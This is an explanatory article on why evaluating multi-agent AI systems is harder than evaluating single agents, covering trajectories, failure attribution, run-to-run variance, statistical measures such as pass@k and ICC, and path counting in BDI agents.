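# Why evaluating multi-agent systems is harder than evaluating single agents

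## Agents, teams of agents and the record of a run

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work together on one task. Software companies use them to write code and to research questions on the web. People who build or buy such a system need to evaluate it to learn how often it gets the task right and what to repair when it fails. This is already hard with a single agent. It is harder with a team because the agents depend on one another's work, and a mistake by one can surface much later in the work of another.

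### Agents and teams

An agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that acts in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three repeated steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the result. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search or a database query. A layer of software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. By this definition, a model that searches, reads the results and searches again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question from memory is not.

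The loop matters for evaluation because nobody fixes the order of actions in advance. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a developer chains several model calls in a set order. An agent chooses its tools as it runs, which the guide treats as a new source of variation. A team adds another source, the handoff, in which one agent decides which agent takes over.

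A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents working on one task, each with its own instructions and its own context (the text available to a model when it acts). Reid and colleagues add that the agents must be able to affect what the others do or know, whether by sending messages or writing to a shared file. Two copies of the same model therefore count as two agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does not count a single model that criticises and rewrites its own draft as a team, because all the decisions pass through one loop.

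Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, counts this design among the most widely used in practice. The orchestrator also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a product of this type in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

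In the main alternative, the agents message one another as equals and settle on an answer through rounds of discussion. Kim and colleagues describe each design by the links it permits. An orchestrator with ten workers has ten links, while ten equals who can all message each other have 45. An evaluator can also read a running summary of the whole task in the orchestrator's messages, but a team of equals may have no agent with such a summary in its context.

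Real products mix the two. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for a feature of its programming tool, distinguishes subagents from experimental "agent teams". Subagents return results to the main agent, while team members share a task list and write to each other's mailboxes, though a lead still assigns work. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found few that deliberately connected agents into teams. The main exception was coding tools, where an orchestrator hands out sub-tasks to workers.

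### A five-step example

Suppose someone asks a team for last year's combined revenue of two companies. Company A took in $40 million and company B $25 million, so the right answer is $65 million. A successful run might go like this:

| Step | Agent that acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Assigns company A to searcher A and company B to searcher B |
| 2 | Searcher A | Reports $40 million |
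| 3 | Searcher B | Reports $25 million |
| 4 | Checker | Reviews both figures and approves them |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Adds the figures and answers $65 million |

A step is one action by one agent, such as a message or a tool call, together with the result the agent gets back. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish. A run's trajectory is the ordered list of its steps, which for a team includes the steps of all the agents and the messages between them. The outcome is the final answer, or the final state of the files or database the agents worked on.

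The table is short because it leaves out the searching. Each searcher would probably make several tool calls before reporting a figure, and each call would be a step. *ReCast* (2026), which trains models to trace failures to their source, used 175 failed runs from two multi-agent systems in one of its tests. The runs averaged 25.1 steps, and the longest had 59.

### Writing a trajectory down

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write a trajectory as an alternating sequence of states and actions. With the actions numbered from 1, to match the table, a run of n steps is

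τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

Here s₀ is the starting situation, a₁ is the first action, s₁ is the situation that results, and so on. This sequence fully records a single agent's run, since only one agent could have acted. For a team, Zhang and colleagues add a label, φ(t), for the agent that acts at step t. In the revenue example, φ(1) is the orchestrator, φ(2) is searcher A, φ(3) is searcher B, φ(4) is the checker and φ(5) is the orchestrator again.

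The notation assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Searchers A and B would probably work at the same time, as the workers in Anthropic's research system do, and then the order of steps 2 and 3 would only reflect how the log was written. This doesn't matter if neither searcher sees the other's work, but if both were editing the same file, the result could depend on the true order of their edits.

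A state sₜ also contains more than any one agent can see. Kim and colleagues give each agent its own history, which starts with the task and gains an entry each time the agent acts and observes something. The agent chooses its next action from that history alone. Searcher A's history contains its assignment and its own searches, but nothing from searcher B's history. The checker may have the two reported figures without the pages they came from. To judge step 4 fairly, an evaluator has to know whether the checker had those pages.

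Whether an evaluator can tell which agent and step caused a failure depends on the trace, the stored record of the trajectory. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of traces that include, for every step, the acting agent's identity, full input and output, and any logs from its tools. Zhang and colleagues' earlier collection, Who&When, includes the outputs but not the inputs. Chen and colleagues reviewed its 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the responsible agent and step from the outputs alone. In the revenue example, an evaluator who had only searcher A's reply could not tell whether the orchestrator had asked for the right year.

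### How evaluators grade a single agent

There is a simple standard procedure for testing one agent with a search tool on the revenue question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes its parts. A task consists of defined inputs and a criterion for success, which here is that the final answer equals $65 million. The evaluator runs the agent on the task several times, because its behaviour varies, and starts each run in a clean environment so that leftovers from earlier runs cannot affect it. A grader then scores each run. If eight out of ten runs pass, the agent scores 80% on that task. Developers usually publish the average score over many tasks.

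The grader may be a person, a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or a model judge. A model judge is a language model that grades in a person's place, which is useful when the answer is a page of prose. Any grader should look at the outcome itself. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

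End-to-end evaluation judges a run by its outcome alone, while step-level evaluation judges the individual steps. End-to-end evaluation relies on two assumptions, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) states as conditions for a rigorous test. An agent must succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and it must receive a passing grade if and only if it succeeds at the task. An agent that guessed the correct answer, $65 million, would break the first condition. A grader that rejected "65,000,000 dollars" because it expected "$65 million" would break the second.

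Errors of the latter kind can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

Single-agent evaluation also assumes that a failed run is the agent's failure, which usually goes unstated because it is trivially true when there is only one agent. Strictly, the score reflects the model and its harness together, and a developer may still have to search for the step that went wrong, but they know which agent to look at.

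### The joint trajectory

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, replace the single agent's trajectory with the joint trajectory as the unit of evaluation, which includes the actions of all the agents and the messages between them. The revenue example shows why the messages are included. The checker's own trajectory is a single approval, and nobody can tell whether that approval was right without the figures the checker received from steps 2 and 3.

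Evaluators therefore have more to record and more to hold fixed when they test a team. For a single agent, Raza and colleagues' test software logs each tool call with its arguments and result. For a team, it must also log the messages, the assigned roles and sub-tasks, when an agent verified work or ended the run, and which agent took each action. To reproduce a single agent's trajectory, an evaluator fixes the environment version, the task, the agent's configuration, the text-generation settings and the random seed. For a team, the evaluator also fixes the membership, the links between members, the communication rules and the orchestrator's policy for directing the work.

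Some measures on the joint trajectory make no use of the label φ(t). Raza and colleagues define a team's unsafe-action rate as

U = (unsafe actions by all agents) ÷ (all actions by all agents)

If one of the five steps in the revenue example broke a safety rule, U would be 0.2 whichever agent had taken it. Other measures that Raza and colleagues propose do cover how the agents work together, such as whether the orchestrator delegates to the right worker and whether the team contains an error or passes it on. The framework's first version defines all of these team measures, including U, but the researchers have not yet put them into operation, so the framework is better evidence of what an evaluator would need to collect than of how well the collecting works.

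### The argument in premises

In a failed version of the revenue run, searcher A reports the previous year's figure of $30 million, the checker approves it, and the orchestrator answers $55 million. The usual argument for grading the answer first has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Valid trajectories are many.** The searchers could have used company filings or news reports, in either order, with two searches or ten, and still have arrived at $65 million. An evaluator who compares a run with one reference path will mark good runs as bad, a fault that *DynSTEER* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents while they run, finds in most existing methods for judging trajectories.
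2. **The outcome does not show which agent erred.** An answer of $55 million fits a searcher who read the wrong year, an orchestrator who asked for the wrong year, and an orchestrator who added badly. In the first two cases the checker also missed the mistake. Failure attribution, the naming of the agent and step responsible, needs the trajectory, and it also needs a rule for choosing among several mistakes, on which researchers differ.
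3. **Judging steps is expensive.** Comparing $55 million with $65 million takes a moment. To judge step 2, someone has to open the pages that searcher A opened and decide whether the right figure was there to find. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to do exactly this for agents that browsed the web.
4. **So evaluation usually starts with the outcome.** The evaluator checks the final result, which is cheap and does not penalise an unexpected route, and examines the steps afterwards if at all.

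The second premise counts against the conclusion, because it implies that grading the outcome cannot be enough for anyone who wants to repair the team. The case for starting with the outcome therefore rests on the other two premises.

The argument may also apply to single agents. A single agent can reach $65 million by many routes too, and Anthropic's guide advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, without limiting the advice to teams. Reading a long trace is slow however many agents wrote it. Even the question of which agent erred, which seems to be the only difficulty unique to teams, has a version for single agents. Chen and colleagues treat a single coding agent's planning and tool-use modules as separate components that can each be at fault.

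## How much repeated runs of one agent differ

An agent that answers the revenue question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow, even with the same model, instructions and tools. A team's answers vary too, but we need to know how much one agent varies before we can tell how much of the team's variation comes from the agents working together.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should in principle give the same output.

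Token sampling is only one source of variation between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces the variation to several layers of an agent, which the table illustrates with searcher A from the revenue example.

| Where variation enters | What might happen to searcher A | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | It words its search query differently | The same model, context, settings and random draws |
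| Model computation | Rounding changes which of two tokens is more probable | Control over the hardware and over how it groups requests |
| Context | The harness supplies different notes from memory | Replaying the stored context |
| Harness | A slow reply triggers a retry | The same software version and timing |
| Tools and environment | The company has updated its web page | Recorded tool results or a snapshot of the page |

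Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but runs can still differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Commercial services process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. The probabilities for an agent's next token therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. This usually doesn't affect which token the software picks, but it can when two tokens are almost equally probable.

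*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) disputes developers' common assumption that temperature 0 and a fixed random seed (the starting number for the random draws) are enough to reproduce a result. How much scores vary between runs depends on the model and on how many digits the hardware keeps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the standard deviation of accuracy (the typical distance of scores from their average) on the competition mathematics problems of AIME'24. With two graphics chips and a coarse number format, it was 5.8 points for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A finer format reduced it to zero for the Llama model but only to 5.1 points for the distilled model. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

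Engineers who control their own hardware can remove much of this numerical variation, though *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that the remedies have drawbacks. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even then, fixing the seed does not stop a web page or database from changing between runs.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much differences between runs affect published scores. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. On tests like this, most researchers run each task once and publish the percentage solved.

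Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two harnesses and tested each pair at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. Each of the 12 configurations made ten passes through the 500 tasks, which gave 60,000 trajectories. Although nothing changed between the passes of a configuration, its best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. With one harness, the model Qwen3-32B solved from 21.4% to 26.4% of the tasks. A developer who saw the lowest pass before a change to the code and the highest after it would have reported a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

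The gap between the best and worst of ten passes overstates how much two passes typically differ, because it compares the two most extreme results. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If scores are normally distributed, two passes with a standard deviation of 1.5 will differ by about 1.7 points on average. That is still nearly as large as many of the improvements developers report from single passes.

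With the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs of model and harness and stayed the same in the other two. The increases may be due to chance, because ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but there is no sign of the large decrease one might have expected.

Lowering the temperature also changed what the test measured. With one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at temperature 0. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide, Anthropic researcher Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another. At temperature 0 it will always get the first right and the second wrong. The answers no longer vary, but the score now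 depends more on which questions are in the test.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two trajectories on the same task first differ within about the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with one harness, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 only delayed the split, moving the median position of the first different token from 5 to 56.

A trivial difference between two runs can grow until one fails and the other succeeds. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B twice began a task in the Django web framework with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first run, it then proposed to search for a particular class, searched a single file and eventually inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it proposed to check the source code, searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

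Most early differences are probably harmless, since two differently worded plans can lead to the same fix. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer trajectories to vary more because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones to test this.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides examples from long tasks. Its agents work through a browser in real business software, usually for more than 100 steps, and earn partial credit for each required result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1 in three runs of a task about a staff grievance, all from identical starting states. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three runs of a task about an expense claim. Shi and colleagues conclude that the environment cannot explain the variation, because they reset it before each run. This is slightly too strong, because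 a reset doesn't control how quickly pages load or when a request times out. They chose these tasks as illustrations, so the scores show how much an agent can vary on one task rather than how much it usually does.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

With repeated runs, an evaluator can report more than an average. Two measures are common. Pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k estimates the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

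pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. If the evaluator has recorded m attempts at a task, pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

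If an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs and k is 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five runs. Only three runs failed, so every set of five includes at least one success, and pass@5 is 1. But only C(7, 5) = 21 sets consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is 21 ÷ 252, or about 0.08.

The choice between pass@5 and pass^5 depends on how the agent is used. If a developer has good automated tests and can discard failed attempts, pass@5 fairly describes what five attempts will deliver. A company whose agent handles refunds gets one attempt per customer and needs it to work every time, so pass^5 is more relevant.

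Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run with the harness R2E-Gym, had an average score (pass@1) of 34.4%. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, was 15.5%. The 37.4-point difference is the share of tasks on which five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. Results varied less for Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, with the other harness. Its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%.

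These figures also show that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

### Separating difficulty from inconsistency

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, puts a number on this distinction. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks:

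ICC = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In this formula, σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance within a task, since the agent's results change from run to run. An agent that scores 50% on a ten-task test has an ICC of 1 if it always solves the same five tasks and fails the rest, but an ICC of 0 if it has an even chance of solving every task.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC of models with web search, running each question 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of questions that require research and tool use, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.304, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between repeated runs of the same question. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. Across all three levels of GAIA, the two models' ICCs ranged from 0.304 to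 0.774.

On the hardest questions, GPT-5's answers varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues read its higher ICC as a sign that it was more consistent as well as more capable. From their figures, the variance within a question works out at about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it did well on some questions and badly on others, which raised the variance between questions even more than the variance within them.

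On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 was again more accurate than GPT-4o (77.3% against 63.5%), but this time its ICC was lower (0.496 against 0.735). An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without the variance within tasks, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting alongside it.

### Telling 31% from 33%

Suppose an agent solves 31% of tasks and a new version solves 33%. How many runs would it take to show that the improvement is real?

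Each run either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). When an evaluator makes n independent runs of each system, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the standard deviation expected from chance) of

SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}

By convention, the evaluator reports a difference only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false alarms to 5%. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because chance will push the observed value below the line as often as above it. To detect a real improvement in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away from zero. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 SE and solving for n gives

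n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For 31% and 33%, this is 7.84 × (0.2139 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,500 runs of each system. On a test with 500 tasks, each system would need about 17 passes. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, telling 31% from 32% would take roughly four times as many runs, while telling 31% from 41% would take fewer than 400.

The calculation treats every run as independent, as if each were on a new task, but seventeen passes through the same 500 tasks repeat each task seventeen times. The consequences depend on what the evaluator wants to know.

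An evaluator may only want to know which system does better on these 500 tasks. The mix of easy and hard tasks is then the same in every pass, so only the run-to-run variation matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of passes each system needs as 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine passes per system instead of 17, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

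If the evaluator wants to know which system is better at coding in general, the 500 tasks are only a sample, and running them more times cannot correct for an unlucky sample. Miller gives an example in which the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, running it four times halves the variance, and unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two-thirds. An evaluator who treats repeated runs of a task as independent will understate the error. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this mistake by keeping all the runs of a task together in its calculations.

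When new tasks are available, spending the budget on them is better than running the same tasks more times. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Comparing the systems task by task, known as pairing, also reduces the number of runs. Two systems tend to find the same tasks hard, so part of the variation in their scores cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other:

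Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the two variances are equal and the scores have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 8,500 runs per system to about 4,250, each on a different task. Miller's worked example with this correlation gives a saving of one-third, but the formula gives one-half. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the paired method is the two-model case of a standard test for comparing any number of models.

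When each system has run only once on each task, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both systems solved or both failed. Suppose an old version of an agent scores 31% on 500 tasks and a new version scores 33%, so they solve 155 and 165 tasks. If the old version solved 40 tasks that the new one failed, and the new version solved 50 that the old one failed, the test statistic is (|40 − 50| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 50) = 0.9, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A ten-task lead would be significant only if the two versions disagreed on about 20 tasks or fewer.

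### When the noise does not matter

In other studies from 2026, repeating the runs did not change the main conclusions. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested 12 models on 258 tasks that involve reading images and using tools. They repeated the full test three times for GPT-5.4 and KIMI 2.6 and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, respectively. They describe this variation as small and report that it did not change the models' ranks.

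Those standard deviations fall within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found, so the two studies largely agree on the amount of noise. The difference is in the gaps between models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% on this test and GPT-5.4 scored 41.5%, and noise of about one point is very unlikely to reverse that lead. Two of the Qwen models scored 35.3% and 34.9%, and their order could easily change in a second run.

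Ma and colleagues also had their model judge grade the same trajectories three times. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for KIMI 2.6. For KIMI 2.6, regrading the same trajectories changed the score about as much as running the agent again, so some of an agent's apparent inconsistency may come from the grader.

Both the noise and the effects were larger in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026). Lehmann and Vahdati asked models to write a harness for playing unfamiliar puzzle games from the test ARC-AGI-3, and then to revise it twice. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward finishing levels in few moves. One harness went from 20.38 to 53.56 after its revisions. They then evaluated the final version nine more times on the same 20 games. The ten scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a mean of 48.53 and a standard deviation of 3.99.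 The published 53.56 was therefore somewhat lucky, but even the lowest of the ten scores was more than double the initial score, so 20 games were enough to establish an improvement of that size.

Scores on individual games varied far more between runs than the total did. The median standard deviation for a single game was 18.78 points. Averaging 20 independent games with that much variation would reduce the standard deviation to about 4.2 points, close to the 3.99 that Lehmann and Vahdati observed for the total. A developer studying why the harness failed at one game would have to deal with the full 18.78 points of variation.

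Lehmann and Vahdati also repeated the before-and-after comparison three times for each of three harnesses, chosen because one's score had originally risen sharply, another's had fallen sharply and the third's had barely moved. The large gain recurred, at 30.82 points, and so did the large loss, at 16.57 points. The third harness lost 1.15 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of −9.64 to +7.33, so three more comparisons were not enough to tell whether the revisions had helped it.

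## How many trajectories a team can produce

When people say that a team can complete a task in many ways, they may mean the trajectories that are possible, the ones that occur in practice, or the ones that differ enough to affect the result. The possible trajectories are the easiest to count, and there are a great many. But most may never occur, and many of those that do may differ only in ways that don't affect the result.

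### Choices and orders

Suppose searcher A takes ten steps and has three options at each, such as opening a company filing, opening a news report or searching again. It then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible trajectories. Three options is a simplification, because an agent writes its search queries as free text. If every wording counted as a separate option, the number would be too large to be useful.

If searcher B works in parallel under the same assumptions, the two agents have 3²⁰ combinations of choices, or about 3.5 billion. Their steps can also fall in different orders. A log of the run has 20 entries, and because each agent's own steps stay in sequence, choosing which ten entries belong to searcher A settles the order. The number of ways to choose them is

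C(20, 10) = 20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Multiplying the choices by the orders gives about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ possible trajectories for the team.

The choices alone do not make the team harder to evaluate than a single agent, since one agent that took all 20 steps would also have 3²⁰ combinations. The different possible orders of steps arise only because two agents work at the same time. The number of orders grows quickly with the size of the team. A third agent with ten steps would raise it from 184,756 to about 5.6 trillion.

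However, few teams let their agents act in any order. Some make them take turns, and others have synchronisation points, where each agent waits until the other has caught up. With one such point halfway through the run, each half has C(10, 5) = 252 possible orders.

| How the two agents work | Possible orders of their 20 steps |
|---|---|
| In parallel, with no waiting | 184,756 |
| In parallel, with one synchronisation after five steps each | 252² = 63,504 |
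| In parallel, with a synchronisation after every step | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| In fixed turns | 1 |

None of these rules reduces the 3²⁰ combinations of choices. Synchronisation can make one agent's behaviour harder to test if the agents use it to exchange results. Without an exchange, searcher A's sixth choice depends only on its own first five, which it can make in 3⁵ = 243 ways. If searcher B reports all five of its own choices at the midpoint, searcher A may take its sixth step in any of 243² = 59,049 situations.

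Many orders are also equivalent. If searchers A and B never read or change anything that the other uses, all 184,756 orders lead to the same result. If each agent edits a shared file once, only whose edit comes first matters, so the orders fall into two groups. With three edits each, there are C(6, 3) = 20 groups. An evaluator who knows which steps affect each other can ignore most of the orders.

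*Repair or Resample?* (2026), which presents a method for debugging teams by replaying their runs, uses a graph of dependencies to show which events must come before others. The graph leaves the rest of the order open. A log records only one of the orders that the graph permits, so two logs that look different may describe equivalent runs.

### Agents with a written list of plans

The example with three options is artificial, but researchers have made exact counts for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, an older kind that does not use a language model. A BDI agent has beliefs, which are data about its situation, and goals, which it pursues with plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, the conditions under which the agent may use it, and a list of steps.

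*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to go home. It can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and it isn't raining, or take the bus at any time. If it walks to the station and finds that the trains are delayed, the train plan fails and the agent picks a plan it hasn't tried yet, which is called failure handling.

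Because the plans are written down, an evaluator can count the possible paths from a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its actions and sub-goals. An agent needs only one plan to succeed for each goal, so the number of ways to achieve a goal is the sum of the ways to carry out each of its plans. The agent has to complete every part of a plan, so the number of ways to carry out a plan is the product of the ways to complete each part.

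Winikoff and Cranefield's smallest tree has one goal and two plans, each consisting of a single action, a or b. Without failure handling there are four paths, because the agent picks a or b and the action succeeds or fails. With failure handling there are six:

- a succeeds
- b succeeds
- a fails, then b succeeds
- b fails, then a succeeds
- a fails, then b fails
- b fails, then a fails

The first four achieve the goal and the last two do not.

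Their next tree has two plans for the main goal. Each plan consists of an action, a sub-goal like the one above, and another action. A plan can succeed in four ways, one for each way of achieving the sub-goal. It can fail in seven ways: the first action fails (1), the sub-goal fails (2), or the last action fails after the agent has achieved the sub-goal (4). For the main goal, the agent can start with either plan and turn to the other if the first one fails, so the totals are

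successful paths = 2 × 4 + 2 × 7 × 4 = 64

failed paths = 2 × 7 × 7 = 98

Without failure handling, the same tree would have only 4 successful paths and 10 failed ones. Winikoff and Cranefield built both trees in JACK, an industrial platform for BDI agents, and forced it through every decision. JACK produced exactly the 6 and 162 paths they had calculated.

The effect of failure handling becomes enormous in larger trees:

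| Tree | Successful paths without failure handling | Successful paths with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 21 goals, 62 actions | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |
| 91 goals, 363 actions | 1,594,323 | about 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Business process at Daimler, 57 goals | 294,912 | about 10¹² to 3 × 10²⁰ |

The first two trees are artificially regular. The Daimler tree comes from a real application, and its range depends on whether each plan has one action or four. For comparison, an ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops can have at most about 7 billion paths.

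Failure handling adds so many paths because each point where a plan can fail becomes the start of another attempt. It also makes the agent much more reliable. If each action in the 91-goal tree has a 5% chance of failing, failure handling reduces the main goal's failure rate from 72% to 0.81%. A large number of possible paths therefore doesn't mean that an agent works badly.

A large number of possible paths also doesn't show that the agent's behaviour varies much in practice, since many of the paths require an unlikely series of failures. In one small tree with 2,946 paths, only 426 have two or fewer failed actions, and only eight have none. But limiting failures doesn't make the larger trees manageable. If at most a tenth of the actions in a path may fail, the 91-goal tree still has about 9 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths.

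All of these figures are for a single agent that pursues its sub-goals one after another. For two sub-goals pursued in parallel, Winikoff and Cranefield multiply by the same C(2l, l) used above for two searchers, where l is the number of steps in each sub-goal. They suggest treating a team as one goal-plan tree shared among several agents, and leave open how many of the resulting orders are equivalent. Their analysis is good evidence that there are many valid trajectories, but it shows that even a single agent can produce them in large numbers.

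A language-model agent has no written list of plans, so nobody can draw its tree in advance. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a BDI agent that did not keep track of the plans it had tried could keep failing forever, which would make the number of paths infinite. A language-model agent can also repeat an action that has just failed, so only a limit on steps, time or money keeps its number of paths finite.

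### Covering branches instead of paths

Testing every path is an unusually strict standard. Programmers more often aim for branch coverage, which requires the tests to exercise every outcome of every decision at least once, but not every combination of outcomes. Searcher A's ten steps with three options each give 59,049 paths, but three runs are enough to cover every option at every step if searcher A always takes the first option in one run, the second in another, and the third in the last. The same three runs can also cover searcher B's options, so adding an agent doesn't have to add any tests.

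*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) applied this standard to the same trees. The 21-goal tree has about 2.5 × 10¹³ paths, counting successes and failures, but 141 tests cover all its branches. The 91-goal tree needs 6,391 tests. A preliminary version, *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), gave lower figures, including 78 tests for the 21-goal tree, but both papers' figures are small enough for the tests to be run. Turning off failure handling greatly reduces the number of paths but makes little difference to the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

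This is a strong reply to the argument that the number of paths makes agents impossible to test, but Winikoff acknowledges that branch coverage is generally regarded as a minimum and that an agent's earlier actions can change the conditions for its later ones. The bus plan may work if the agent tries it first but fail if it has already walked to the station and spent its money on a train ticket. Tests could cover both plans without ever trying them in that order.

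Testers can cover every pair of options from different steps instead of every complete path. Two steps with three options each have nine such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen runs at most will cover all the pairs among 20 steps. This suits teams better than branch coverage does, because it tests each of searcher A's choices with each of searcher B's. It can still miss a failure that requires three particular choices together.

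### What language-model agents change

These methods assume that testers can list a program's options and make it take a particular one. Neither assumption generally holds for a language-model agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO military sources, for such assumptions. It identifies eight that agents weaken, four of which directly affect the selection of tests.

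| Assumption | Why it is weaker for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can represent many cases | Similar requests can lead to very different trajectories | The team finds company A's revenue easily but misreads company C's accounts |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to read as it runs | Searcher A reads whatever pages its search returns |
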